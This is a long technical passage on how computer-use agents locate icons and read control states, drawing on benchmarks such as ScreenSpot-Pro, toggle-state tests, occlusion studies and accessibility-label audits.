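On everyday screens, models that answer with coordinates have closed most of the gap between text and icons. In 2024, SeeClick, a 9.6-billion-parameter model, found 72.2 percent of the desktop text targets in ScreenSpot and 30.0 percent of the desktop icons. *GUI-G²* (Tang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reported 95.9 and 88.6 percent for a 7-billion-parameter model.

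Their main change was to the training signal. Many earlier methods gave the model a reward of 1 if its answer landed inside the target and 0 if it didn't. Tang and colleagues used a reward that falls gradually with distance from the target's centre:

*R* = exp(−½ [(*d*ₓ/σₓ)² + (*d*ᵧ/σᵧ)²])

where *d*ₓ and *d*ᵧ are the horizontal and vertical distances from the centre, and σₓ and σᵧ are half the target's width and height. Suppose the target is a 24-pixel icon and the model aims 13 pixels to the left of its centre, just outside the edge. The older reward is 0, the same as for a guess on the other side of the screen. The new one is 0.56, so the model learns that it was close. A second term rewards a predicted box that matches the target in size and position.

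This model scored 93.3 percent on ScreenSpot-v2, a revised version of the benchmark. Tang and colleagues counted 63 errors on icons and 19 on text, so icons accounted for 77 percent of the failures. Error rates are a fairer comparison, because these counts depend on how many targets of each type the benchmark has. The model missed 8 to 12 percent of icons and 2 to 6 percent of text targets, depending on the platform.

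Tang and colleagues' experiments only partly support their conclusion that the remaining failures come mainly from not understanding what icons mean, rather than from poor aim. On ScreenSpot-v2, the model found 72.1 percent of desktop icons with an all-or-nothing reward and 89.3 percent with graded rewards. The graded rewards improved training on location but added no information about what any icon does, so the large share of icon errors they removed must have had a cause other than misunderstanding icons.

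Many of the remaining errors may still come from icons whose meanings the model never learned. Its accuracy fell from 93.3 to 88.7 percent when it wrote out its reasoning before answering. Reasoning can help a model choose between meanings it has learned, but it can't supply the missing ones.

### ScreenSpot-Pro and professional software

Professional programs are much harder. *ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,581 instructions, each with its own screenshot, from three operating systems and 23 professional applications, including Photoshop, AutoCAD, MATLAB and Excel.

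People with at least five years' experience with each program made the labels during their normal work. When they pressed a shortcut key, a tool took a screenshot and displayed it over the screen. They then drew a box around the target and wrote the instruction while they still remembered what they were doing. At least two annotators reviewed every example to check that the instruction had only one correct target and that the box fitted the clickable area.

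Targets in ScreenSpot-Pro cover 0.07 percent of the screen on average, compared with 2.01 percent in ScreenSpot. On a 4K screen, 0.07 percent is a square about 76 pixels on a side, and many icons are smaller. Li and colleagues preferred screens with resolutions above 1920 × 1080, captured both monitors where an expert used two, and turned off display scaling. Many people scale up the display on a high-resolution monitor, so their controls would be easier to see than those in the benchmark.

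The benchmark counts a target as an icon only if it has no text with it, so a toolbar button with a picture and a printed name counts as text. The split therefore compares controls with and without words, which is the comparison that matters for text extraction. The counts by application in the *ScreenSpot-Pro Leaderboard* (2025) add up to 977 text targets and 604 icons.

The first results, in January 2025, were poor. Of the models that Li and colleagues tested without a search method, the seven-billion-parameter OS-Atlas-7B did best, finding 28.1 percent of text targets and 4.0 percent of icons. GPT-4o, a much more capable general model, found 1.3 percent of text targets and no icons.

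| Model | Parameters | Results from | Text | Icons | All targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas-7B | 7 billion | January 2025 | 28.1% | 4.0% | 18.9% |
| UI-TARS-72B | 72 billion | 2025 | 50.9% | 17.6% | 38.1% |
| GUI-G²-7B | 7 billion | July 2025 | 64.7% | 19.6% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B after AutoGUIWorld training | 35 billion, 3 billion active at a time | October 2026 | 72.0% | 32.9% | 57.1% |
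| GPT-5.6 Sol | not stated | September 2026 | not stated | not stated | 76.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | not stated | September 2026 | not stated | not stated | 87.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | not stated | September 2026 | not stated | not stated | 92.7% |

The last three scores come from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in September 2026, at first to a limited set of business customers (Fortune, 2026). The models had no tools, so they presumably could not crop or enlarge the screenshot. The score for Claude Fable 5 comes from Mythos, the same model with fewer safeguards.

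OpenAI does not split the scores by target type, but the number of icons sets a limit. GPT-6 Astra's score means that it missed about 115 of the 1,581 targets. Even if every one of those was an icon, it would have found

1 − 115/604 ≈ 81 percent

of the icons. Its true icon accuracy is therefore between about 81 and 100 percent. The same calculation gives a minimum of only about 40 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, so that model could have had a wide gap between text and icons or none at all.

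The weak icon scores from 2025, and from small models in 2026, are therefore a poor measure of what the best models can do from a screenshot. But they still matter for agents that work from text. If a light captioning model names the icons and the main model receives only the list, the main model can make little use of its own knowledge of icons. When the caption for a three-dot icon is "a loading or buffering indicator", a better main model wouldn't fix the error, because it receives only the caption. A strong model that also receives the screenshot can at least compare the caption with the picture.

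### Why icons lag behind text

Li and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to unfamiliar icons. Professional programs are designed for users who already know the icons, and the icons' specialised meanings rarely appear in the web data from which models learn. Size may also contribute, since small models have more trouble finding small targets, and professional screens are full of them. Models may also rely on reading, since they can often find a target by matching the words of an instruction to text on the screen, without knowing much about the control.

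If small size were the whole explanation, enlarging the screen would help with icons about as much as with text. Li and colleagues tried this with a search method in which GPT-4o suggested likely areas and OS-Atlas-7B looked for the target in enlarged crops. The table shows what share of each model's errors disappeared under this method and under each of two kinds of additional training.

| Change | Text accuracy | Icon accuracy | Text errors removed | Icon errors removed |
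|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching enlarged crops (OS-Atlas-7B) | 28.1% → 64.1% | 4.0% → 22.4% | 50% | 19% |
| Training with graded rewards (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | 38.9% → 64.7% | 7.1% → 19.6% | 42% | 13% |
| Training on generated screens (Qwen3.5-35B-A3B) | 41.2% → 72.0% | 16.2% → 32.9% | 52% | 20% |

The three changes are quite different, but each removed about half of the text errors and no more than a fifth of the icon errors. Small size and poor aim therefore explain much of why both scores were low, but this is fairly strong evidence that they don't explain the gap between text and icons. The enlarged crops test size most directly, but imperfectly, because GPT-4o may have been worse at guessing where an unlabelled icon was.

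The generated screens come from AutoGUIWorld, whose developers wanted training examples from many programs without installing them. One model plans a task as a series of actions, an image generator edits the screenshot to show the result of each action, and another model marks where to click. This produced 79,266 examples. Training on them improved icon accuracy in all six categories of software, with gains ranging from 12.4 points for programming tools to 24.5 points for office programs.

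Generated screens may be a poor way to learn what professional icons mean. The AutoGUIWorld team found that a classifier could barely distinguish small patches of generated icons from similar patches of real ones on Ubuntu and Windows, but an icon can look realistic without being the one AutoCAD uses for a given command. A model trained on such screens would get plenty of practice at locating small pictures and reading labels, but less at learning real symbols, which fits the pattern in the table.

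Training on real screenshots doesn't necessarily make a model more accurate on icons. In *Continual GUI Agents*, Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026) compared five methods of training small models on phone screens and then on desktop screens. In four of them, the desktop training improved accuracy on desktop text more than on desktop icons. With GUI-G², text accuracy rose from 78.8 to 88.2 percent while icon accuracy stayed at 61.4 percent. The amount of training data therefore seems to matter less than whether it includes the right icons with the right meanings.

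The evidence that rarity makes icons harder to find is mixed. GUI-G²-7B found 32.7 percent of the icons in Word, PowerPoint and Excel but only 12.5 percent of those in engineering programs, which fits that explanation. But it also found only 21.3 percent of the icons belonging to Windows, macOS and Linux, which can hardly be rare in web data. The same model found 88.6 percent of desktop icons on ScreenSpot, where targets are much larger, so small size is the more likely cause of its low score on the operating-system icons.

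Reliance on reading is harder to test separately, because a model that doesn't know an icon has to rely on nearby text. The closest evidence is that OmniParser's written list improved GPT-4V's icon accuracy without changing the icons on the screen. A cleaner experiment would show a model the same icons with and without their names printed beside them. Judging by the present results, small targets lower the scores for both text and icons, and most of the remaining difference between the two comes from models not knowing what an unlabelled icon does.

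### A settings screen without words

Users have also run into these problems outside benchmarks. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing*, interviewed 14 people who had used computer-use agents and analysed 221 Reddit posts. One participant, a director of technology, described an agent operating a vehicle's settings screen, where "from start to finish it's all icons, no text". The agent did not recognise the heated-seat symbol. It also couldn't tell the driver's seat from the passenger's, which the screen distinguished only by icons.

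The same participant pointed out that a wrong click on a car's screen could lock or unlock the doors or switch the power off. Misreading a heated-seat symbol is a minor problem if the agent stops there, but a much more serious one if it tries the neighbouring icons to see what they do.

Other accounts in the study describe similar problems. An agent struggled to find the "user agreement" checkbox, which had no text near it, on a music app's login page. Another repeatedly opened Feishu, a workplace chat app, when its user asked for the Edge browser, because the two looked alike. A third participant noticed that accuracy fell as buttons got smaller. Sometimes the agent interpreted the picture correctly but still missed the target. When users drew grid lines over a screenshot to help, it often got only one of the two coordinates right.

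These are recollections of agents from 2025 or earlier, and 14 interviews cannot show how often such failures occur. The recollections are still useful because an agent has few other ways to identify an icon on a vehicle screen. In many desktop programs, an agent can rest the pointer on an icon until a tooltip appears and then read the name with OCR. This does not work on a touchscreen, which has no pointer. The application may supply icon names, but only if its developers wrote them.

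Someone who knows the vehicle could also give the agent a list of what each symbol means. This is manageable for a few dozen fixed symbols, but Li and colleagues consider it impractical for programs such as Origin, a data-analysis package whose toolbar has too many functions to describe in full.

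## Telling apart similar elements and states

A parser can find and correctly name every control on a screen and still leave out information the agent needs. Often only a patch of colour or a thin line shows whether a switch is on, a button is disabled or a tab is selected. Two "Delete" buttons can look alike and differ only in the row they belong to. If the element list omits these differences, no model can recover them from the list. A model that also receives the screenshot may still misread it.

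### Two screens, one list

Suppose the weekly report switch in the settings window from the first section shows its state only by colour, green for on and grey for off. The parser outputs "a toggle switch" at the same position either way, so the lists are identical. An agent told to make sure the report goes out should click the switch only if it is off, but it can't tell that from the list.

Let *c* be the probability that the agent clicks when it receives this list. It is right with probability *c* if the switch is off and 1 − *c* if it is on. These two probabilities always add up to 1, so no agent that receives only the list can be reliably right on both screens. Over many such windows, if a fraction *p* of the switches are on, the agent's accuracy is

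*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)*c* ≤ max(*p*, 1 − *p*)

If 80 percent of the switches are on, the best policy is never to click. That policy is right 80 percent of the time, but it fails in every window where the agent needed to click. A better language model can't beat this limit because it depends only on the list.

Clicking and checking the result doesn't help either, since the list looks the same after the click. The agent needs other evidence, such as a "Report paused" message, a note from an earlier step, or the screenshot itself.

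The same argument applies to a disabled Save button, a selected tab, or a colour swatch that the parser describes as "a coloured square". It also applies when the instruction mentions a colour. *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (2026) describes test cases in which the instruction contradicts the screen, for example by asking for a blue button when the only button is red. The agent should stop, but it can't detect the contradiction if its list has no colours.

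### Fields that restore the difference

An extra field in the list can make the two screens distinguishable again.

| Difference on the screen | Field to add | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Switch on or off, button disabled, tab selected | State | Software has to classify every such control, and sometimes gets it wrong |
| Colour swatch, coloured status dot | Colour | The agent has to know what each colour means in that program |
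| Identical buttons in different rows | Row | Software has to group elements, and the list gets longer |
| Control with its label beside it | Neighbouring text | The nearest text may belong to another control |
| Half-hidden control | Visible area | Software has to work out which window is on top |

The most direct fix for the switch is to include its state in the description, and "on" or "off" adds only a token or two. But a wrong state may do more harm than a missing one, and the agent gets no sign of the error.

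A program can easily measure colour without a model by averaging the pixels inside the box, but interpreting the colour is harder. Green may mean "on" in one app and "recommended" in another, and a dark theme can change every colour on the screen. A name like "blue" is also ambiguous when a palette contains four blues, so the colour field may need numerical values. Palettes cause problems in practice, including in Windows Agent Arena, a benchmark of Windows tasks.

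Row names can make a list much longer. In a table with 40 rows and three buttons per row, adding a five-token name to every button adds 600 tokens per step, or 30,000 over a 50-step task. Nesting the buttons under one name per row uses fewer tokens, but the parser then has to find the rows correctly. Labelling each element with neighbouring text is shorter but less reliable. If a line reads "Wi-Fi", switch, "Bluetooth", switch, the first switch may be equally close to both words.

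Some interface states are hard to see in any screenshot. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) analyses 335 failures and traces 88 of them to screen evidence that did not match the live interface. Its recommendations include telling the agent whether something covers a control, which element has keyboard focus, whether a dialog is blocking the rest of the window, and how recent the evidence is.

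### Seven alarms and seven similar buttons

OmniParser has trouble with repeated elements. In an example from Microsoft Research, a screen showed seven alarm times, each with a similar button to enable it. The task concerned the 7:30 alarm, but GPT-4V failed to pick its button, number 27.

GPT-4V still had the alarm times in this case, because they were visible in the numbered screenshot it also received. But it had to match the numbers to the times with little help from the button descriptions. The researchers suggested adding finer descriptions to repeated elements so that the model could account for the repetition.

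For an alarm list, ordinary code could probably tell identical "Enable" buttons apart by adding nearby text to their names. If a button and the text "7:30" overlap vertically, the code can rename the button "Enable, 7:30". This rule fails when a page arranges its items as cards in a grid, because several cards then sit side by side in the same row. The code would have to find the edges of each card first.

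### Switches that are already right

The most detailed evidence on how agents read states comes from *See, Think, Act* (Wu, Mao and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether agents on phones could follow instructions such as "turn on Bluetooth", including when Bluetooth was already on.

Wu and colleagues collected screenshots from six public datasets, selecting those with instructions to turn something on or off. They used OmniParser to find more clickable elements on the same screens. Two vision-language models, Qwen-2-VL-72B and GLM-4V, then independently judged whether each element, marked with a red box, was a toggle (a switch, checkbox or similar two-state control). If both judged that it was, each model labelled what the toggle controlled and whether it was on. Wu and colleagues kept only the 40,918 toggles for which the two models' labels matched.

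Requiring agreement makes labels more reliable, provided the two models tend to make different mistakes. In a sample of 100, the models were right 81 and 80 percent of the time. If their errors were independent, matching labels would be right with probability

(0.81 × 0.80) / (0.81 × 0.80 + 0.19 × 0.20) ≈ 0.94

In a manual check of 200 of the final labels, 91 percent of the states and 92.5 percent of the functions were correct. The difference could be due to chance, or the models may have mislabeled some of the same toggles. Filtering by agreement also removes many of the hardest toggles, so the benchmark is probably easier than a random sample of phone screens.

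Each toggle produced two cases. If Bluetooth is on, "turn off Bluetooth" requires a click, while "turn on Bluetooth" requires the agent to declare the task complete. Wu and colleagues reserved 8,184 of the 81,836 cases for testing. An agent that always clicked would choose the right type of action exactly half the time. To be fully correct, a click also had to land on or very near the switch.

| Model | Change needed: chose to click | Change needed: hit the switch | Already right: clicked anyway | Already right: hit the switch | Fully correct, all cases |
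|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.9% | 15.3% | 36.1% | 3.0% | 37.1% |
| GPT-4o | 97.0% | 6.6% | 48.8% | 2.4% | 27.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.9% | 21.9% | 60.1% | 9.3% | 30.3% |
| Qwen-2-VL-72B | 96.2% | 53.9% | 20.7% | 6.3% | 66.4% |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 95.4% | 60.0% | 30.7% | 11.1% | 64.1% |
| UI-TARS-7B | 94.3% | 54.9% | 48.3% | 17.6% | 47.5% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 98.5% | 52.1% | 64.1% | 28.7% | 44.0% |

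Every model tended to click the switch even when it was already in the correct state. Qwen-2-VL-72B had the best result, but it is hard to compare with the others because the same model helped label the data.

GPT-5 scored low overall more because it clicked in the wrong place than because it misread switches. It chose the right type of action in 75.4 percent of cases, so perfect clicking accuracy alone would have doubled its score from 37.1 percent. Some of the misses may come from the test itself, because Wu and colleagues gave the proprietary models a prompt that was written for UI-TARS and does not specify the coordinate scale.

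Poor aim also hid some wrong decisions to click. GPT-5 decided to click in 36.1 percent of the cases where the switch was already set correctly, but hit the switch in only 3.0 percent. With perfect aim, the same decisions would have flipped more than a third of those switches. Newer models aim much better, judging by their ScreenSpot-Pro scores. But every task in that benchmark has a target to locate, so the scores don't measure whether the models have also become better at leaving a switch alone.

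In a live test on an emulated phone, OS-Atlas-7B was told to turn on Wi-Fi when it was already on. The agent misread the switch as off and clicked it, then kept turning Wi-Fi on and off until the task failed.

### Supplying the state and training agents to use it

Wu and colleagues also tried telling the models to pay attention to the state of the switch. They conclude that prompting brings no fundamental improvement, which seems too harsh for the proprietary models. The instruction reduced GPT-5's rate of unneeded clicks from 36.1 to 15.0 percent and cut the rates for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro by nearly half each. GPT-5's overall score still reached only 46.4 percent because the accuracy of its clicks barely changed.

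In another experiment, agents kept the screenshot and also got the labelled state in the prompt, which is equivalent to adding a state field as accurate as the labels.

| Model | Unneeded clicks, screenshot only | Unneeded clicks, state supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2-VL-72B | 20.7% | 7.7% |
| GUI-R1-7B | 40.4% | 26.8% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 39.2% | 28.2% |
| UI-TARS-7B | 48.3% | 42.7% |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 30.7% | 30.0% |
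| OS-Atlas-7B | 64.1% | 61.7% |

A state field removes the information loss, but a small model may not use it. OS-Atlas-7B still clicked most of the time when the prompt stated that the switch was already in the right position, so its main problem was deciding what to do with the state rather than detecting it.

Training worked much better. Wu and colleagues trained four small agents to reason in three steps: identify the current state, work out the desired state from the instruction, and click only if the two differ. They also trained the agents on ordinary phone tasks to preserve their other skills. The agents' overall scores rose from 44.0–64.1 percent to 77.6–79.7 percent, and unneeded clicks fell below 4 percent for all four. However, the agents became slightly more likely to stop when they should have clicked, and they still hit the switch only about 60 percent of the time when a click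 was needed.

Each part of the reasoning seems to matter. When Wu and colleagues trained OS-Atlas-7B without the step that identifies the current state, it scored 73.4 percent instead of 79.7. Leaving out the step that works out the desired state had a similar effect.

Errors in the labels may partly explain the trained agents' scores. The agents chose the labelled type of action about 96 percent of the time. If only 91 percent of the state labels are correct, an agent that read every switch correctly would score about 91 percent. The trained agents have probably learned some of the labelling models' mistakes, although the 91 percent estimate comes from a check of 200 labels and could be off by about four points either way.

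Training raised OS-Atlas-7B's success rate from 10 to 55 percent on 20 tasks in an Android emulator, where mistaken labels could not inflate the scores. AgentCPM-GUI-8B's rate rose from 20 to 42.5 percent, and UI-TARS-7B's rose from 35 to 40 percent, a gain of one task.

A state field based on labels that are 91 percent accurate would also be risky. In the earlier example, 80 percent of the switches were on and the agent had to make sure all of them were. If the field is wrong for 9 percent of the switches that are on and 9 percent of those that are off, it wrongly lists 7.2 percent of all switches as off and correctly lists 18.2 percent as off. An agent that trusted the field would click all of these, and 28 percent of its clicks would turn off a report that was already on.

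### Half-hidden controls and duplicate icons

Many desktop screens contain several overlapping windows, but most grounding benchmarks show one application at a time. In *WinDeskGround*, Zhao, Chen and Wang (2026) created crowded desktops by combining 585 screenshots of real Windows applications on a 2560 × 1440 background. This let them control the number of windows, how much of the target was visible, and how closely other elements resembled it.

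One benchmark used OmniParser to find interface elements and a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, to describe them, because OmniParser's own descriptions were too inaccurate. This produced 1,356 instructions with known targets. Five open models then had to give the coordinates of each target.

Clutter alone did little harm. The three best models, UGround-7B, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and InfiGUI-G1-7B, kept their accuracy between 70 and 80 percent even with 12 windows on the screen. Covering part of the target had a much larger effect, reducing their accuracy from over 75 percent when the target was fully visible to below 20 percent when only 30 to 50 percent of it was showing.

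Similar elements also had little effect on their own, but this test was lenient. Zhao and colleagues placed the similar windows behind the target window to separate the effects of similarity and occlusion, so a model could do well by choosing whatever was in front. That strategy would fail on a real desktop if the wrong "Login" button were in front.

The benchmark also has five difficulty levels that combine all three factors. InfiGUI-G1-7B was the most accurate model on the second, third and fourth.

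| Level | Windows | Visible part of target | InfiGUI-G1-7B's accuracy | Cases with an accurate target box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4–6 | 80–90% | 61.6% | 98.4% |
| 3 | 6–9 | 70–80% | 44.9% | 97.4% |
| 4 | 8–12 | 50–70% | 21.4% | 91.6% |
| 5 | 10–15 | 30–50% | about 10–11% | 79.6% |

With a single window, the same model scored over 80 percent. Faulty cases explain some of the decline at the top level, where a fifth of the boxes are inaccurate and 15 percent of the instructions fit more than one target. They explain very little of the decline at level 3, where nearly all the boxes are accurate and at least 70 percent of each target is visible.

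Two of UGround-7B's mistakes are typical of the differences between how people and models read screens. Asked to click "Like" in a video player, it chose an identical thumbs-up icon in the background content, although the player was clearly in the foreground. In the other case, a window covered part of a "Paste" option, leaving half of its icon and some of its text visible. A person could still recognise the option, but the model chose a similar, fully visible icon elsewhere.

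Partial covering creates another problem for agents that click the centre of a box. If a button runs from *x* = 100 to 200 and another window covers everything to the right of 140, the button's centre, at 150, lies under the other window. An agent that correctly identifies the button will therefore still click the wrong program. A box around only the visible part would have its centre at 120, where a click would reach the button.

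An agent can often avoid both problems by bringing the right window to the front before it reads the screen. WinDeskGround tests models on still images, where they can't do this, so its scores probably understate what a complete agent could achieve.

### Setting an exact value

A slider has many states, and choosing the right entry in a list isn't enough to set one. If a volume slider runs from *x* = 200 at 0 percent to *x* = 600 at 100 percent, setting it to 30 percent means releasing the handle at

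200 + 0.30 × (600 − 200) = 320

An agent that clicks the centre of the slider's box will hit pixel 400 and probably set the volume to 50 percent. Each percentage point is four pixels wide, so a coordinate-grounded agent also has little room for error. A more useful list entry would include the current value and the ends of the scale, so that code could calculate where to click. Where the program allows it, typing a number or pressing an arrow key is safer.

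*FineState-Bench* (Ji, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,209 test cases from desktop, web and mobile interfaces, covering 23 types of control. Each case specifies an exact result, such as a slider value, a date or a colour. The model gives one point to locate the control and another to operate it. The benchmark uses separate boxes to mark the whole control and the part that produces the desired change.

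The best of the eight models, UGround-7B, located the right control in 53.0 percent of cases but reached the exact state in only 22.8 percent. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rates were 36.4 and 10.0 percent. The gap between the two rates was among the largest for sliders and much smaller for steppers, which change a value by a fixed amount with each click.

Ji and colleagues then gave Gemini 2.5 Flash hints that the model had generated itself in a separate step. A written description of the target raised desktop accuracy only from 0.7 to 0.8 percent. A suggested box around the place to operate raised it to 13.1 percent, and the box and description together raised it to 15.4 percent.

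The screenshots are static, so no slider moves. For nearly every model, the score for reaching the exact state equals the score for hitting the right region, which suggests that the benchmark mostly measures how accurately models target a region. The models are old by the standards of late 2026. The closed models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the results are better evidence of which controls are difficult than of how well current agents handle them.

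### Visual errors in newer models

More recently, *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (Choi, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, on complete desktop and web tasks and used another model to classify its failures. One category, "visual state misunderstanding", covers misreadings of what is on the screen, such as thinking a closed menu is open or being wrong about which object is selected. In one example, the agent entered a formula in a spreadsheet's "Total Hours" column instead of "Total Earned".

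This category appeared in 73.1 percent of the failures on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. A failure could belong to several categories, and 82.6 percent also involved a misunderstanding of the task or the next step. Misread states were common, but they did not necessarily cause 73.1 percent of the failures.

Choi and colleagues tried to reduce these errors by showing the agent images from similar past tasks. Full screenshots lowered the share with misread states only to 69.6 percent, and cropping them to the relevant area lowered it to 68.3 percent. The share fell to 32.3 percent when the system also selected crops to match the current subtask and added examples of recovering from mistakes. The agent's success rate rose from 18.3 to 27.2 percent. Examples seem to help a model read a state only if they show the same sort of control or situation.

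The strongest models make far fewer visual mistakes, but such mistakes still account for most of their errors on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find simple. One asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign, a small visual detail much like the colour of a switch. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and closely related questions. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest consistency score, 92.4 percent, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

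Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers across all 18 models. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with these questions than with text and symbolic ones. An agent that misreads a switch may therefore gain little from thinking longer about the same screenshot.

These figures can't be turned into an error rate for screens, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions on which a failure would be surprising, and many of the images are not interfaces. Results also depend heavily on the choice of questions. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), another collection of visual questions that people can solve, the best of eight models found the right answer within three tries only 65.6 percent of the time.

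## Relying on the labels that an application supplies

An application stores the text of its labels and the state of its switches, and it can pass both to other software directly. Screen readers, programs that read interfaces aloud to blind people, have relied on this for decades. Computer-use agents can use the same information and avoid most of the errors described so far. But many of the labels exist only if a developer wrote them, and the information doesn't always match what is on the screen.

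### What a tree contains

An accessibility tree has a node for each element of the interface. The details of its format currently differ between Windows, macOS, Android and web browsers. *MCP-Driven Accessibility Tree Standardization for AI-Powered Screen Reader Agents* (Ramineni, Saksena and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format in which every node has an identifier, a role (such as button), a name, a set of states (such as focused, disabled or expanded), an approximate position, and a list of the nodes inside it. A browser builds its tree from the DOM, with help from ARIA (Accessible Rich Internet Applications), attributes that developers add to a page's code to specify an element's role, name or state.

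A well-made version of the settings window from the first section might supply these nodes:

| Role | Name | Value or state |
|---|---|---|
| Text field | Weekly report to | billing@example.com |
| Button | Delivery options | |
| Switch | Send weekly report | on |

Unlike the parser's list, the tree records that the switch is on and that the email address is a real entry. It also gives the gear's function without a captioning model.

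An accessibility tree supplies text as characters, so small type, pale grey lettering and a shrunken screenshot can't garble it. *TimeWarp* (2026), which tests web agents, shows an early Wikipedia home page as HTML, as an accessibility tree and as a screenshot. The tree has a link named "RecentChanges", and an agent that reads the tree gets that exact spelling at any screen resolution. Each link is also a separate node, so neighbouring links don't merge as they can with OCR.

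The DOM contains the same text but surrounds it with code for layout and styling. In *Building Browser Agents*, Vardanyan (2025) gives the example of a "Total Weight (kg)" form field that takes more than 100 lines of HTML. In the accessibility tree it takes two nodes, a heading and a text box, and the text box node also records that the field is required and has keyboard focus. To fill it in, the agent gives the node's number and the text to type. Vardanyan founded a company that makes a browser agent of this kind, and his account draws on about a year of running it.

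A complete tree can still be too long. Liu and colleagues, who developed TACTILE, report that applications may expose hundreds or thousands of nodes, many of them decorative, redundant or off-screen. Their software shortens the list before the model receives it, but this can remove an element the agent needs later.

### Controls without names

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read*, measured how often Android elements have the descriptions they need. They examined 17.4 million elements from two collections that researchers use to train and test agents. Rico contains 66,261 screens from a 2017 crawl of more than 9,300 free apps. AndroidControl, from 2024, contains recordings of people doing tasks, from which they used 49,822 screens from about 700 identifiable apps.

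Under the audit's rule, an element needs a description if it shows no text and is either an image or something the user can operate. The rule excludes embedded web pages and containers, which only group other elements. Coverage is the share of elements needing a description that have one.

| Elements that need a description | Rico | AndroidControl |
|---|---|---|
| All | 17.74% | 57.27% |
| Buttons | 45.28% | 72.26% |
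| Images | 9.62% | 58.42% |
| Input controls | 2.20% | 27.21% |
| Tappable pictures without text | 33.20% | 62.75% |

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich warn that this comparison of two datasets does not measure change over time. The datasets also differ in Android version and in how their makers chose the apps and captured the screens. AndroidControl's apps are probably better maintained than those in Rico's broad sample. AndroidControl's screens list many more elements, so an average screen still has about 12 that lack a needed description, compared with about 6 in Rico.

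Input controls, such as text fields, checkboxes, switches and pickers, have the worst coverage in both collections. Counting the hint text inside empty fields as a name raises AndroidControl's figure only to 30.99 percent. The tree may correctly give an unnamed switch's state as "on" without recording what the switch controls.

The audit probably overstates how many controls an agent can't identify. It checks only for descriptions, so it counts a switch without one as unlabelled even if the next node contains the word "Bluetooth". An agent can often work out the name from that node, although it may pick the wrong neighbour when several are close by. The tree also doesn't distinguish decorative images from meaningful ones, so some images in the count don't need a description.

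An element can have a description that isn't useful. In Rico, 10.25 percent of the descriptions were placeholders, such as "image", "button", a single character or the element's internal identifier. In AndroidControl, the share was 1.95 percent. The researchers found the placeholders with a list of keywords and simple rules, which can't catch a description that is fluent but wrong.

User ratings don't predict which apps have good labels. Label coverage in the Rico dataset was 19.38 percent in apps rated below 3.5 and 17.61 percent in apps rated above 4.5. Most people never encounter the labels, so they have little reason to rate an app lower when its labels are poor.

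Missing labels can also affect what a benchmark measures. In AndroidControl, the pictures without text that people tapped had descriptions 69.96 percent of the time, about nine points more often than the other tappable pictures on the same screens. About 3.5 of those points came from which picture people chose, and the rest from which screens their tasks took them to. A benchmark built from these recordings therefore tests agents on targets that are somewhat easier to identify from text than the rest of the interface.

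### Websites and desktop programs

WebAIM, an accessibility organisation, scans the home pages of the million most popular websites every year. According to *The WebAIM Million Report 2026* (Lancaster and Cutmore, 2026), the average page in the February 2026 scan had 6.9 form inputs, and a third of all inputs had no proper label. More than a quarter of images had missing, repetitive or otherwise questionable alternative text (the written description of an image). Agiledrop's *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement* (2026) reports that 30.6 percent of the pages had at least one empty button. An agent that reads the tree can tell that such a button exists but not what it does.

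Websites appear to label form inputs much better than Android apps do, but the two studies use different criteria. WebAIM accepts several kinds of label, including visible text that the code links to the field, while the Android audit's main figure counts an input as labeled only if the element itself has a description. WebAIM also scans only home pages, and many of the forms that agents fill in are behind a login.

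Placeholder names are common on the web too. WebAIM (2025) found that for 13.4 percent of images with alternative text, that text was something like "image", "blank" or a file name, or repeated the text next to the image. Developers have added much more ARIA code in recent years without fixing the problem. In 2026, pages with ARIA averaged 59.1 detected errors and pages without it averaged 42. Pages that use ARIA also tend to be more complex, so these averages don't establish Agiledrop's conclusion that wrong ARIA is worse than none, though it may be true of a particular button.

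A scanner can detect a missing label from the code alone, but software or a person has to compare a label with the element it describes to detect that it is wrong. Large scans therefore probably undercount inaccurate and unclear labels. *AccessGuru* (2025), which uses language models to find and correct accessibility errors, treats inaccurate image descriptions and unclear button labels as a separate class of error from faulty code.

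Comparable percentages for desktop software are hard to find, but developers describe similar problems. *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of computer-use agents for blind people, used the names, roles, coordinates and hierarchy that Windows supplies, and warns that other operating systems may expose less. Liu and colleagues, whose tool works best on macOS, found controls with a role but no name and large containers with no useful nodes inside. Some controls also listed actions that did not reliably change anything.

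Even an operating system's own settings program can be largely missing from the accessibility tree. *ScaleCUA* (2025), a project that collects training data for agents on several platforms, reports that macOS System Settings draws some of its controls in private layers with no accessibility tree. The project's developers used OmniParser to recover those controls from screenshots.

Cleaning up a tree can remove more controls. On macOS, ScaleCUA's software discards nodes whose text, description and value are all empty. This keeps clutter out of training data, but an agent with the same filter would lose every unnamed button, including ones a person could recognise from their icons.

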